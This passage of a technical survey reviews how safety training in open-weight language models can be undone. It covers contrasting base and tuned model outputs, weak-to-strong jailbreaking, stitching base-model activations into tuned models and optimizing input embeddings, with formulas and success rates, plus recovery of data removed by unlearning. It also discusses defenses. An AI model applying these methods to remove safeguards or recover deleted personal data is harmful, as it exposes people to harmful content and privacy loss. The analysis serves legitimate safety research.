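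| | Refuse | Comply | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| Tuned model | 0.90 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| Base divided by tuned | 0.11 | 15 | 7.5 |
| Contrast, $\alpha = 0.5$ | 0.01 | 0.41 | 0.58 |
| Contrast, $\alpha = 1$ | 0.001 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

At $\alpha = 1$, the formula multiplies each base probability by the ratio in the third row, then scales the results to sum to one. The chance of a refusal drops from 10% in the base model to about 0.1%, so the contrast also removes nearly all the refusals that the base model produces on its own. The formula promotes any token that training made less likely, whether or not it is harmful, and this includes the "other" token.

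Where the two models agree, the ratio is 1 and the output is what the base model would have written. Where they disagree, the output moves away from the tuned model, including from anything useful it learned, so an attacker doesn't get the tuned model's skills without its refusals. The attack uses the tuned model as an example of what to avoid, to make the base model more harmful than it was. Zhou and colleagues describe their aim in much the same way.

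### What the token-by-token version loses

The formula above is exact for whole answers, but a language model writes one token at a time, and summing over every possible answer to find the scaling constant is infeasible. Zhou and colleagues instead use an approximation from Mitchell and colleagues that applies the formula separately to each next-token distribution. They note that theory gives only a loose bound on the error this introduces.

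Writing $R$ for the ratio of base to tuned probability, the exact distribution for the next token is

$$\pi_{\text{reversed}}(y_t|x,y_{<t}) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{base}}(y_t|x,y_{<t})\;R(y_t)^{\alpha}\;\mathbb{E}_{\text{future}\sim\pi_{\text{base}}}\!\left[R(\text{future})^{\alpha}\right].$$

The shortcut drops the last factor, which averages over everything the base model might write next. That factor is large for tokens that lead to text where the two models disagree.

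Suppose an answer can open in two ways, and both models give each opening a probability of 0.5. After the first opening, the models give every continuation the same probability. After the second, the base model gives a harmful answer half the time and backs out half the time, while the tuned model gives the harmful answer only 5% of the time. With $\alpha = 1$, the missing factor is 1 for the first opening and $0.5^2/0.05 + 0.5^2/0.95 \approx 5.26$ for the second. The second opening therefore has a probability of 84% under the exact formula, but 50% under the shortcut, because both models give the opening the same probability.

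Researchers have studied the same problem in a simpler setting, where they raise a single model's probabilities to a power to improve its reasoning. *Reasoning with Sampling* (2025) proves that applying the power to each token gives a different distribution from applying it to whole answers, because the token-by-token version doesn't account for how the power sharpens later choices. *Reasoning with Sampling* (2026), a different paper with the same main title, constructs a two-token example in which the two methods assign the higher probability to different first tokens. The whole-answer version is hard to compute because it requires summing over all possible completions (*Scalable Power Sampling*, 2026).

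The difference can be large in practice. In *Ensembling Language Models with Sequential Monte Carlo*, Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-2 two prompts, one asking for a favorite physicist and one for a favorite author, and multiplied the resulting probabilities to find completions that suited both. The token-by-token product gave too much weight to bland phrases such as "a great guy", which begin with words that are likely under either prompt. The product over whole strings gave more weight to "Carl Sagan". The whole-string scores had a correlation of 0.958 with those from a prompt that asked outright for a physicist and author, while the token-by-token scores had a correlation of 0.090. The same mechanism applies to the attack, but the numbers don't carry over, because the experiment used a small, old model and multiplied probabilities, whereas the attack divides them.

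How much the attack loses by using the shortcut probably depends on how far into the answer safety training changes the model's predictions. If the two models differ only in their probabilities for the token that decides between refusing and complying, the missing factor is close to 1 in either case, and the shortcut is nearly exact. Llama-2's chat model is close to this case because its divergence from the base model falls sharply after the first few tokens. The shortcut should do worse on a model whose predictions stay far from its base model's throughout the answer.

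### Does it double the harm?

Zhou and colleagues tested four pairs of models with 7 billion parameters: Llama-1 with Vicuna, Llama-2 and Mistral with their own chat versions, and Alpaca with Beaver. Alpaca is already instruction-tuned, so only three of the four starting models are strictly base models. The researchers took 200 harmful and 200 harmless queries from each of three datasets: Anthropic-HH, ToxicChat and OpenAI's moderation test set. They sampled answers with five random seeds and scored them with OpenAI's moderation tool, which takes only the answer as input, and Llama Guard, a classifier that also takes the query.

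In the full method, the pre-trained model has a system prompt that tells it to behave maliciously, while the tuned model has its usual prompt. The malicious prompt could account for much of the method's effect, so the researchers also tried it alone on each model. They also contrasted the pre-trained model under the malicious prompt with the same model under a benign one, without using the tuned model. The table shows the share of harmful answers, averaged over all queries and both judges.

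| Pair | Pre-trained model, hostile prompt | Tuned model, hostile prompt | Contrast without the tuned model | Full method | Full method relative to first column |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-1 | 19.5% | 5.5% | 26.4% | 32.0% | 1.6 times |
| Llama-2 | 21.3% | 2.1% | 28.0% | 37.0% | 1.7 times |
| Mistral | 15.3% | 11.1% | 16.9% | 27.0% | 1.8 times |
| Alpaca | 27.4% | 9.0% | 47.5% | 57.6% | 2.1 times |

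According to the paper's abstract, the method "doubles the harmfulness of pretrained models". Only Alpaca reaches that, and it is the one that isn't really a base model. The result also depends on the strength of the reversal, which the researchers didn't seriously try to optimize. In a different comparison that used one strength for all models, Llama-2 rose to 42.2%, about double its starting rate, while Alpaca fell to 47.0%.

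A good part of the gain doesn't require a tuned model. Contrasting the pre-trained model with itself accounts for 14% of the total improvement for Mistral, 43% for Llama-2, 55% for Llama-1 and 67% for Alpaca. The tuned model itself adds between 6 and 10 percentage points in each case, which is a real effect but a good deal smaller than the headline improvement.

The averages also combine quite different results for harmful and harmless queries. On harmful queries alone, the full method raises the rate from 32% to 43% for Llama-1, 32% to 46% for Llama-2, 27% to 38% for Mistral and 42% to 62% for Alpaca, a relative increase of a third to a half. The relative increases are larger on harmless queries, where Llama-2's rate, for example, goes from 11% to 28%, but these don't help someone who wants an answer to a harmful request. Zhou and colleagues explain that the hostile prompt tends to produce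 a few harmful tokens even in answer to an innocent question, after which the contrast treats the whole text as a harmful conversation and pushes it further.

The full method had the highest rate in 43 of the 48 combinations of model pair, query set, query type and judge. All five exceptions involved harmful queries scored by OpenAI's moderation tool, and in four of them the contrast without a tuned model did better. Neither judge measures whether an answer is correct or useful, which matters because the method steers away from a model that had learned to be helpful.

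### Too much contrast, and whether safer models backfire

In these tests, the share of harmful answers usually rose with $\alpha$ at first and then fell. Zhou and colleagues compare this to reward over-optimization, in which a model trained too hard on an imperfect reward scores well but gives bad answers.

One possible cause is that a tuned model gives tiny probabilities to many tokens that have nothing to do with harm, and dividing by a tiny number produces a huge one. With enough contrast, these tokens dominate the output. If we add to the earlier example a nonsense token with a probability of 0.001 in the base model and 0.000001 in the tuned model, ignoring the tiny adjustment this requires elsewhere, its share of the contrast is about 1% at $\alpha = 0.5$, 10% at $\alpha = 1$ and 91% at $\alpha = 2$.

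The formula also predicts that safer models should backfire more. Suppose a developer trains with a true safety reward $r^*$ and a KL penalty of weight $\beta$, so that a smaller $\beta$ allows safety to change the model more. The tuned model is then proportional to $\pi_{\text{base}}\,e^{r^*/\beta}$, and reversing it gives

$$\pi_{\text{reversed}} \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{base}}\,e^{-(\alpha/\beta)\,r^*}.$$

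Only the ratio $\alpha/\beta$ matters, so stronger safety training has the same effect on the reversed model as a larger $\alpha$.

To test this, Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned a starting model on Anthropic-HH and used DPO to produce seven safety-trained versions of increasing strength. They also trained seven versions directly toward harmful answers, and used a separate reward model to score the safety of all the models' outputs. Over most of the range, the safer the trained model was, the more harmful its reversal was. More surprisingly, the reversal was also more harmful than a model trained directly toward harmful answers at the same strength.

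The pattern did not hold for the most strongly trained models. Reversing them often produced answers too short to contain much harmful content, and did far worse than direct training unless $\alpha$ was small. Zhou and colleagues suspect that strong harmfulness depends on choices across a whole answer, which the token-by-token shortcut can't reproduce.

So the backfiring still occurs with the approximation, at least up to a point. But this experiment nearly guarantees that the formula's assumptions hold, since every model had the same starting point, the same training method and a single reward. A commercial chat model meets none of these conditions.

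Zhou and colleagues ran another comparison that bears on the same issue, though for a different purpose. Several of the models share a vocabulary, so they could contrast each pre-trained model with the tuned models of other families at the same strength. Of the three tuned models, Llama-2's chat model was the safest when given a hostile prompt, followed by Vicuna and then Beaver. Contrasting the Llama-1 base with them gave harmful rates of 33.5%, 32.0% and 24.7% respectively, and the Llama-2 base gave 42.2%, 41.3% and 31.8%. In both cases, the safer the tuned model, the higher the harmful rate. The order changed when Alpaca was the starting point (46.2%, 42.8% and 47.0%). The tuned models differ in many ways besides safety, so this is weak support for the idea, but it comes from models that people actually used.

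It also shows that the chat model doesn't have to be fine-tuned from the base model it is paired with. The Llama-1 base did slightly better with Llama-2's chat model than with Vicuna, which was fine-tuned from Llama-1. So keeping a base model private doesn't rule out this attack if another untuned model has the same vocabulary.

### Shifting a large model with a small pair

Mitchell and colleagues originally used the contrast to improve models. Fine-tuning a model with 70 billion parameters is expensive, so they measured how fine-tuning changed the log probabilities of a 7-billion-parameter model and added that change to the log probabilities of the large base model. The combined model got its fine-tuned behavior from the small models and most of its knowledge from the large one. Averaged over three model families, this gave nearly 70% of the improvement in factual accuracy that fine-tuning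 the large model would have brought.

Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Weak-to-Strong Jailbreaking on Large Language Models*, turned this into an attack, which first appeared in 2024. The target is a large safety-tuned model, and the attacker also runs two small ones, one safe and one unsafe:

$$\tilde\pi(y_t) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{large}}(y_t)\left(\frac{\pi_{\text{small, unsafe}}(y_t)}{\pi_{\text{small, safe}}(y_t)}\right)^{\alpha}.$$

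The formula for weak-to-strong jailbreaking becomes the one for emulated disalignment if the base model replaces both the large model and the small unsafe one, and its tuned version replaces the small safe one. In practice, emulated disalignment starts from a base model, whereas weak-to-strong jailbreaking starts from the large tuned model and keeps its skills wherever the two small models agree. The small models disagree mostly at the beginning of an answer, so the large model writes the rest largely by itself. Running two 7-billion-parameter models alongside a 70-billion-parameter target adds about 20% to the computation.

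An attacker can use an unmodified base model as the small unsafe model, or make one by fine-tuning a small chat model on harmful examples. Zhao and colleagues tried both methods against the chat versions of Llama-2, using two sets of harmful requests, AdvBench and MaliciousInstruct.

| Target and requests | No attack | Small base model as the unsafe one | Small fine-tuned model as the unsafe one |
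|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 13B, AdvBench | 1.3% | 39.8% | 99.4% |
| Llama-2 13B, MaliciousInstruct | 1.0% | 37.0% | 99.0% |
| Llama-2 70B, AdvBench | 0.2% | 35.7% | 99.2% |
| Llama-2 70B, MaliciousInstruct | 0.0% | 35.0% | 100.0% |

The near-perfect success rates that made this attack well known therefore come from using a model deliberately trained to be harmful. With only the base model, the attack succeeds on a little over a third of the requests.

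A likely reason follows from the formula. If post-training changed the small and large models in the same way, then at $\alpha = 1$ the correction cancels that change, and the large model behaves like its own base, which sometimes refuses and has difficulty following instructions. In the three-token example, suppose a large tuned model gives "refuse", "comply" and "other" probabilities of 0.95, 0.01 and 0.04. Multiplying by the ratios from the small pair and rescaling gives 0.19, 0.27 and 0.54. Refusal becomes much less likely, but a model that never refuses could reduce it further than the small pair can.

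Attacks that succeed more often don't always produce more harmful answers. On AdvBench with the 13-billion-parameter target, an older attack that searches for the best sampling temperature succeeded 94.0% of the time, but its answers averaged only 2.54 on a reward model's harm scale. The base-model version of weak-to-strong averaged 3.07, although it succeeded far less often. The fine-tuned version averaged 3.85, compared with 3.36 for the small unsafe model alone, which suggests that the large model contributes knowledge of its own. A comparison of wording also showed that the large model's answers weren't just copies of the small model's.

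Even a pruned model with only 1.3 billion parameters broke the 70-billion-parameter target on 74.0% of AdvBench requests. Zhao and colleagues also report rates above 99% for three other model families, but these are much less informative because two of the targets, Vicuna and InternLM, already failed on 85.0% and 92.1% of AdvBench requests without an attack. The third, Baichuan2, failed on 67.7% without one.

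The paper's proposed defense is to train the target briefly to make harmful answers less likely. This lowered the attack's success by only 5 to 10 points.

### Current models and defensive uses

Both attacks were tested on models from 2023, and there seems to be no published test of either on a current reasoning model. The closest recent evidence comes from *Controlled Decoding Attacks on Black-Box LLMs* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), which tested a related attack that also alters the choice of tokens during generation but uses no base model. In most comparisons, this attack drew more harmful answers from GLM-5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash than prompt-based attacks did.

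Reasoning before answering could make a model more or less vulnerable. It gives the model more chances to notice that something is wrong, but an attacker who can alter the model's probabilities can also alter its reasoning. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026) describes it as an open question whether longer thinking helps models resist such attacks or whether the attacks take effect early in the thinking. It also cites earlier findings that many poorly aligned reasoning models recognize harmful prompts and lean toward refusal through most of their thinking, then lose that tendency just before they answer. If so, applying the contrast near the end might be enough, but nobody appears to have tried this with a base model.

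The same arithmetic can also strengthen safety training. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* lowers the probability of tokens that the base model favors over the tuned one. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, this cut the success rate of an attack that supplies the start of a harmful answer from 47.5% to 0.2%, with little effect on ordinary benchmarks. A company that runs the model on its own servers could use this method, but it would have to run a second model too. The method doesn't stop someone who has downloaded the weights, because they can leave the correction out. Auditors amplify the difference in the same direction to make rare behaviors of the tuned model easier to find.

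### Recovering deleted data

This method can also expose changes other than safety training. Privacy laws in Europe and California give people a right to have their data deleted, so a developer may have to remove someone's records from a model already trained on them. Exact unlearning retrains the model from scratch without the records. Approximate unlearning adjusts the existing model, which takes less compute but doesn't guarantee removal. Researchers have generally regarded exact unlearning as the gold standard because the new model was never trained on the deleted data.

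Wu, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Gold Standard*, showed that this protection can fail if an attacker also has the old model. They assume that the old model's probabilities lie somewhere between those of the new model and those of the deleted text, and extrapolate to estimate the latter:

$$\log q = \log p_{\text{new}} + w\,(\log p_{\text{old}} - \log p_{\text{new}}).$$

Setting $w = 1 + \alpha$ gives $q \propto p_{\text{old}}^{1+\alpha}/p_{\text{new}}^{\alpha}$, the same formula as before, with the old model as the base and the unlearned model as the tuned one. To keep unlikely tokens from dominating $q$, Wu and colleagues consider only tokens that are reasonably probable under the old model.

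They fine-tuned two small models, Phi-1.5 and Llama-2-7B, on three collections of text, then repeated the training without a tenth of the data. The attacker knows the beginning of each deleted passage, or the question for the fictional biographies, and tries to recover the rest. The table gives the share of passages recovered in full.

| Deleted text | Model | New model alone | Old model alone | Both models |
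|---|---|---|---|---|
| News articles | Phi-1.5 | 0.4% | 10.1% | 22.4% |
| News articles | Llama-2-7B | 1.3% | 38.4% | 43.8% |
| Fictional biographies | Phi-1.5 | 0.5% | 7.0% | 12.0% |
| Fictional biographies | Llama-2-7B | 1.0% | 9.3% | 13.3% |
| Biology papers | Phi-1.5 | 0.9% | 6.9% | 19.2% |
| Biology papers | Llama-2-7B | 0.6% | 5.0% | 7.5% |

The new model alone reveals almost nothing, so exact unlearning works as intended against an attacker who has only that model. Deleting data from the new model can't stop the old one from leaking. The deletion also creates a second model that lacks exactly the deleted text, and comparing the two models makes that text stand out. Comparing them helped less when the old model had memorized its data more thoroughly, since there was less left to find.

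Wu and colleagues also tried the attack on 1,000 synthetic medical records, where an attacker might know a patient's name, date of birth and date of visit. The attack recovered 14% of the deleted records in full using the old model alone, and 21% using both models.

As with safety training, a cleaner change was easier to exploit. On the fictional biographies with Phi-1.5, the attack recovered between 7.3% and 9.0% of the passages after six kinds of approximate unlearning, compared with 12.0% after exact unlearning. The approximate methods had damaged the new model in other ways, which obscured the difference that the attack relies on. Deliberate attempts to obscure it were less successful. Adding up to ten times as much unrelated data as had been deleted reduced recovery only slightly, and adding noise to the training worked only when there was enough to ruin the model. Most of the difference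 between a chat model and its base is also unrelated to safety, so the result for unrelated data is a reason not to rely on that difference for protection.

The main objection to attacks of this kind is that attackers can rarely get both models. Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2026) make this objection in *Label Leakage Attacks in Machine Unlearning*, arguing that an operator normally overwrites the old model when it deploys the new one. Their experiments are on image classifiers, and they use the argument to motivate attacks that need only the unlearned model.

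The objection is mostly right for a model that runs only on a company's servers. Wu and colleagues concede that an attacker may not be able to access the old model there, although one who had already tried to extract the data could have saved the old probabilities. The objection fails for open-weight models, because people routinely keep earlier versions for fine-tuning and an operator can't overwrite a file on someone else's computer. It is even weaker for base models, which developers usually leave online next to the tuned versions.

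## Putting the base model's activations into the tuned model

Emulated disalignment combines two models' predictions after each model has finished computing. Someone with both sets of weights can also join the models partway through, by running the text through the base model's first layers and then through the tuned model's remaining layers. This works only if the tuned layers can use vectors that the base model computed.

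### Why the two activation spaces match

Separately trained models can use different entries of their activation vectors to represent the same concept. Suppose one model represents harmful requests as (1, 0) and harmless ones as (0, 1), while another uses (0, 1) and (−1, 0). The second model's vectors are the first model's rotated by 90 degrees, so both sets carry the same information. But the first model's vector for "harmless" would mean "harmful" in the second.

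Aligning two such spaces means finding a map that turns each vector from one model into the other model's vector for the same input. If the rows of $A$ and $B$ hold the two models' activations for the same inputs, the best rotation $R$ minimizes

$$\|AR - B\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad R^{\top}R = I.$$

Models of different sizes need a more general map, because their activation vectors have different numbers of dimensions. *PRISM* (2026), a study of tool-calling models, fits a matrix $W$ and an offset $b$ so that $h_{\text{large}}(x) \approx W h_{\text{small}}(x) + b$ on harmless inputs. Researchers can use the same method to align embeddings, the vectors that a model looks up for each token before its first layer. Each token has its own embedding, so two models with the same vocabulary provide a matched pair of embeddings for every token.

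A base model's activations can usually be put into its tuned version without a map between the two models' activation spaces. Fine-tuning starts from the base model's weights and changes most of them only slightly, so each activation coordinate keeps roughly the same meaning.

Cosine similarity and centered kernel alignment (CKA) are two ways to check how close the two spaces are. Cosine similarity compares two vectors entry by entry, so it would be zero for the toy models above. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) tracks it during training by pausing every 400 examples and comparing the model's activations on fixed test texts with those from before training. CKA compares which inputs produce similar activations in each model. It ignores rotations, so it would rate the toy models as identical. A high CKA score therefore doesn't guarantee that vectors can be copied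 between two models without a map.

How similar the two models' activations are also depends on the input text. *Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations Across LLM Architectures* (2025) found that the base and instruct versions of Gemma-2-9B have similar activations at every depth on web text, but that the similarity is much lower in the later layers on instructions. The activations differ most on the kind of input that post-training targets, which includes harmful requests.

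A more direct test is to join part of one model to part of the other and see whether the result works. *Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* (2025) describes this method, called stitching, as a measure of how well the rest of one model can use another's representation. Researchers often train a small connecting layer between the two parts, but this can make the results misleading. In *Model Stitching*, Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023) found that small image networks joined by a trained connector could reach high accuracy even when the joined layers were at very different depths. They suspect that the connector produces some other vector that happens to give the right answer, instead of matching the later layers' usual input. Copying activations without a connector avoids this problem.

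### Activation stitching

Sharma and Trivedi (2026), in *Representational Inertia*, copied activations directly between base and tuned models. They ran both models on the same text and replaced the tuned model's activations after layer $l$ with the base model's, at every token position. The tuned model's later layers then completed the computation, and the procedure repeated for each new token. In a model with $L$ layers, this amounts to running

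$$f^{\text{tuned}}_L \circ \cdots \circ f^{\text{tuned}}_{l+1} \circ f^{\text{base}}_l \circ \cdots \circ f^{\text{base}}_1,$$

where $f_i$ is the computation in layer $i$. The method needs no training and no search for a prompt. When $l$ is zero, the result is the tuned model, and when $l = L$, it is the base model in all but the final conversion to logits. The behavior has to change somewhere in between, so the informative part is how early it does.

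The experiment used six pairs of base and tuned models and 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, a standard benchmark. A Claude model labeled each answer as a refusal, an attempt to comply, or degenerate (such as gibberish or repetition). The refusal rate excludes degenerate answers. The table gives the depth at which the refusal rate had fallen halfway from the tuned model's to the base model's.

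| Tuned model | Halfway depth | Refusal with deeper stitches |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B chat | 31% | Almost zero, but about half of the answers are degenerate |
| Mistral-7B Instruct | 31% | Almost zero |
| OLMo-2-13B Instruct | 35% | Down by almost half |
| Qwen2.5-14B Instruct | 58% | Down to the base model's rate, which is already high |
| Qwen2.5-7B Instruct | 75% | Down by almost half |
| Tülu 3 8B (supervised fine-tuning only) | 88% | Down by almost half |

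All six models date from 2023 or 2024. The depths are also only approximate. For Qwen2.5-7B, which has 28 layers, the halfway point is layer 21 in the main experiment, but other experiments in the same paper use layer 17 or 24.

A fall in refusals also overstates what an attacker gains. Replacing the first 10 of Llama-2's 32 layers cut refusals from 97% to 28% of answers, but only 34% were attempts to comply, and the other 38% were degenerate. Qwen2.5-7B stayed coherent, and at layer 24 it complied with 41% of the requests and refused 56%.

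The researchers also tested whether models decline offers of power, agree with whatever opinion the user states (sycophancy), answer factual questions correctly (TruthfulQA) and continue everyday scenarios sensibly (HellaSwag). All four usually moved toward the base model's behavior as the stitch went deeper. Most models ended up failing to decline power in 60–80% of cases. Those cases were not necessarily power-seeking, because the judge was told to group fluent answers that hedged or drifted off the question with answers that expressed a desire for power. A base model with no training as an assistant would often hedge or drift like this.

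The depth depended on the behavior as well as the model. In Tülu 3, sycophancy returned about a quarter of the way through the network, while refusal lasted until 88% of the way through. Sharma and Trivedi suggest that supervised fine-tuning alone may leave only superficial changes, which fits the sycophancy result but not the refusal result.

Qwen2.5-14B's refusal rate fell least, but it fell all the way to its base model's rate, so there was little left to reverse. Its result on power-seeking is more unusual, because it still declined power about 70% of the time, more often than its base model did. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen model did not show the same resistance, and the paper does not explain the difference.

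Stitching can also repair a model. Sharma and Trivedi tested this on a version of Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct that had been trained on bad medical advice and, as a result, also gave harmful answers to unrelated questions. Inserting the original model's activations at layer 20 of 48 reduced the rate of those answers from 35.6% to 5.0%, although the model's medical advice remained worse than the original's. Backdoors, in which a trigger phrase sets off a planted behavior, were harder to remove. One remained essentially intact until the stitch passed 55% of the model's depth, and disappeared by 77%.

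### Is the stitched model just a base model?

Sharma and Trivedi conclude that the tuned layers after the stitch "cannot restore what training installed". A simpler explanation is that the stitched model behaves like the base model because most of its layers come from the base model. At the halfway point for Tülu 3, for instance, 28 of the 32 layers do.

Some of the controls rule out a third possibility, that the swap merely damages the model. Random noise as large as the difference between the two models' activations left Llama-2 refusing 98% of requests. Base activations from unrelated text produced gibberish. The effect therefore depends on how the base model processes the request, but both explanations predict that.

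A better test keeps the number of base layers fixed and changes their position. Replacing only layers 3 to 10 of Llama-2 with base layers cut refusals to 33%, although three quarters of the model was still tuned. Replacing eight layers from layer 14 onward left refusals at 97%. In Llama-2, therefore, the position of the base layers matters more than their number. In Qwen2.5-7B and Tülu 3, no group of eight base layers brought refusals below 88% and 72% respectively, so the simpler explanation remains plausible for those two models.

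The output probabilities are consistent with this split. With the stitch at layer 10, Llama-2's predictions were still closer to the tuned model's (a KL divergence of 0.62) than to the base model's (1.03). With the stitch at layer 21, Qwen2.5-7B's predictions were already very close to the base model's (0.12) and further from the tuned model's (0.72).

The base model also has to contribute throughout the answer. When the researchers replaced activations only for the prompt and let the tuned model write the answer by itself, Llama-2 kept refusing at every depth. At layer 28, Tülu 3 refused 72% of requests, compared with 34% under the full stitch.

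In their unlearning experiments, they stitched the original model's activations into models that had unlearned hazardous biology, and accuracy on multiple-choice questions returned to about the original level. A control showed that the original model had supplied the answers, so the recovery was not evidence that the unlearned models still had the knowledge. In the control, the original model saw the same questions with the answer options in a different order. After a stitch into RMU, one of the unlearned models, the answer matched the correct letter for the original model's version 64% of the time and the correct letter for RMU's own version only 12% of the time. In a separate test without the original model, removing one direction from RMU's activations raised its accuracy from 31% to 49%, so some of the knowledge had survived.

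The most surprising results come from models that Sharma and Trivedi fine-tuned themselves on a mixture of refusals and ordinary helpful answers. Every version refused at least 99% of the harmful requests. When they trained all the weights of Llama-3.1-8B, refusal fell halfway in only three of five runs, and only after the base model supplied 30 or 31 of the 32 layers. At that point the answers were mostly degenerate, not compliant. With LoRA training on the same data, refusal reached the halfway point somewhere between layers 12 and 20. With full fine-tuning of Qwen2.5-7B, it never fell that far in five runs.

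A model made up almost entirely of base layers can therefore still refuse, and a few tuned layers at the end can sometimes supply what the base layers lack. This contradicts the paper's general conclusion, so the training recipe evidently matters a lot. However, the tuning taught these models little besides refusal, and commercial models may behave differently.

To separate the two explanations for a released model, one could measure a skill unrelated to safety that the model learned in post-training, such as following detailed instructions. If refusals disappeared but the skill remained, stitching would have removed safety while leaving the other tuning in place. If both disappeared, the attacker would have indirectly rebuilt the base model. The closest available evidence points toward the second outcome, since scores on TruthfulQA and HellaSwag also fell by almost half. Stitching in activations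 from a helpful-only model instead of the base model would also be a cleaner test. Sharma and Trivedi ran neither test on the six pairs, and they didn't compare the quality of the stitched models' harmful answers with that of the base models' answers, so it isn't clear that stitching offers an attacker anything the base model alone doesn't.

The stitch may be more useful for training. The researchers taught Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to recover its refusal after a stitch that covered the prompt and the first ten tokens of the answer. On new harmful requests under the same stitch, refusals rose from 54.8% to 95.4%, compared with 60.6% after ordinary refusal training. The paper's table shows that these results are for plain requests under the stitch, although its introduction describes them as results on jailbreaks. Across 26 jailbreak techniques, refusals rose from 51.0% to 74.6%. When the stitch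 lasted for the whole answer, the trained Llama-3.1 model refused 65.1% of requests, and none of the training methods tried on Llama-2 got above 5%. Someone running the weights can keep the stitch in place throughout the answer, so this training protects better against ordinary users than against people with the weights.

### Where safety training sits

If a stitch at layer 10 removes refusal, safety training may have made its main changes in the first ten layers. Or it may have made changes throughout the model, with the later ones too weak to cause refusal without the early ones. The reverse stitch, with tuned layers first and base layers after them, helps distinguish these cases. If the resulting model refuses, the change is mostly early.

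Sharma and Trivedi found roughly this for refusal. In Qwen2.5-7B and Tülu 3, the reverse stitch reached the tuned model's refusal rate at the same layer where the forward stitch had removed half of it. In Llama-2, the forward stitch took effect at layer 10, and the reverse stitch reached 90% of the tuned rate at layer 14. For sycophancy, however, the early tuned layers never made the base model match the tuned model's rate in Llama-2 or Tülu 3.

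Zong, Mohanty and Krishnamachari (2026), in *Localizing Safety Alignment*, also moved tuned parts into a less safe model, but chose them by type as well as depth. Their larger test used RealSafe-R1-7B, a safety-trained version of a DeepSeek reasoning model, and 100 harmful requests that only the safety-trained version refused. The DeepSeek model has also been through post-training, so it isn't a true base model. Transplanting the feed-forward layers, which process each token separately, restored 61 refusals, while transplanting the attention layers, which move information between tokens, restored 8. Feed-forward layers hold most of a model's weights, which could explain part of this gap. Transplanting them also led to 33 refusals of harmless requests.

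Layers 8 to 11 restored the most refusals of any single group of feed-forward layers, but only 13. Six of the seven groups together restored 64, slightly more than all seven did. Like the Llama-2 result, this suggests that several layers jointly produce refusal.

Other studies point to the middle of the network too. *Layer-wise Swapping for Generalizable Multilingual Safety* (2026) found that safety tuning changed the middle layers of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 3 8B more than multilingual tuning did. In *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs* (2025), safety training only the middle third of Qwen2.5-14B's layers balanced safety and reasoning better than training earlier or later layers. *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty* (2026) used CKA to study training that erodes safety, and found that the changes specific to safety peaked in layers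 15 to 19 of a 7B model.

Not all the evidence agrees. *Geometry-Guided Constraint Learning for LLM Safety Classification* (2026) trained classifiers to detect harmful content from the activations at different layers. In Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, accuracy tended to increase with depth (rank correlation 0.93). The trend was weaker and statistically uncertain in Qwen3.5-9B-Instruct, and absent in that model's base version.

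These studies measure different things, so the layers that changed most aren't necessarily the ones where harmfulness is easiest to detect, or the ones whose removal stops a refusal. Across 29 combinations of model and behavior, Sharma and Trivedi found that the location of the largest weight changes didn't reliably predict the depth at which stitching took effect. Stitching depth is therefore a poor guide to where safety training changed the model, unless a reverse stitch gives the same depth.

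### Attacks on input embeddings

Someone who holds only the tuned model can also interfere with its vectors, starting with the input. An ordinary prompt can contain only the embeddings of real tokens, but anyone who runs the weights can feed in any numbers they like. Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues (2024), in *Soft Prompt Threats*, used this freedom to attack models from 2023. They kept the weights fixed, added a few free vectors $e_{\text{adv}}$ to the embeddings $e$ of a harmful request, and adjusted those vectors to minimize

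$$\mathcal{L}\left(F(e \,\|\, e_{\text{adv}}),\, y\right),$$

where $F$ is the model, $\|$ joins the two sequences, $y$ is an agreeable opening to the answer, and the loss $\mathcal{L}$ is low when the model gives $y$ a high probability. The search is much faster than one over text because the vectors can change smoothly, whereas tokens can only be swapped one for another.

With separate vectors for each request, the attack succeeded on every request for Llama-2 and Mistral, and on at least 99.4% for Vicuna. These figures count a request as broken if any answer during the search succeeded, and the judge only searched for refusal phrases. On Llama-2, the first answer that began with the target opening succeeded only 68.5% of the time. A single set of vectors optimized on half of the requests also worked on nearly all the others, by the same generous count.

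Li, Fung and colleagues (2026) later improved the method in *Adaptive Prompt Embedding Optimization for LLM Jailbreaking* by adjusting the embeddings of the request itself instead of adding new ones. The changes are so small that converting each vector to its nearest token returns the original text. Their attack outperformed every other attack they compared it with, including adversarial suffix searches and attacks that add vectors. *Soft Prompts for Evaluation* (2025) instead uses optimized input vectors to measure how accessible a capability is.

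Optimized vectors rarely correspond to usable text, so these attacks don't work on a service that accepts only words. *Optimizing Against Safety Representations* (2026) calls this a "projection gap", because replacing each vector with the nearest real token often destroys the effect. The paper also tested a known method that includes this conversion in the search, but it performed poorly in jailbreak tests.

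A base model could in principle supply a better target for the search than a fixed opening phrase, but there is very little work on this. *SoK* (2026), a September survey of jailbreaks, has a category for attacks that optimize against a model's internal features, but there seems to be no published attack that searches for an input whose activations in the tuned model match the base model's. The nearest work uses outputs from other models that lack safeguards. In *AdvPrefix*, Zhu, Amos and colleagues (2024) collected openings from uncensored models and kept those that the target model was both likely to produce and likely to continue harmfully. Using these openings instead of the usual fixed one raised the success rate of a standard suffix search on Llama-3 from 16% to 70%. They also cite 2024 work by Thompson and Sklar that takes its targets from a fine-tuned copy of the model under attack.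 A raw base model might do worse as a source of targets, since its answers often ramble and a tuned model may be unlikely to produce them.

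## Reading and reversing the difference in weights

Emulated disalignment and activation stitching both require running two models together. Someone with both sets of weights can instead combine them once, by arithmetic, and run the result as an ordinary model. If $\theta$ stands for all of a model's weights, the weight difference is $\Delta = \theta_{\text{tuned}} - \theta_{\text{base}}$, and the formula

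$$\theta(\lambda) = \theta_{\text{base}} + \lambda\Delta$$

traces a straight line through the two models.

### Moving along the line

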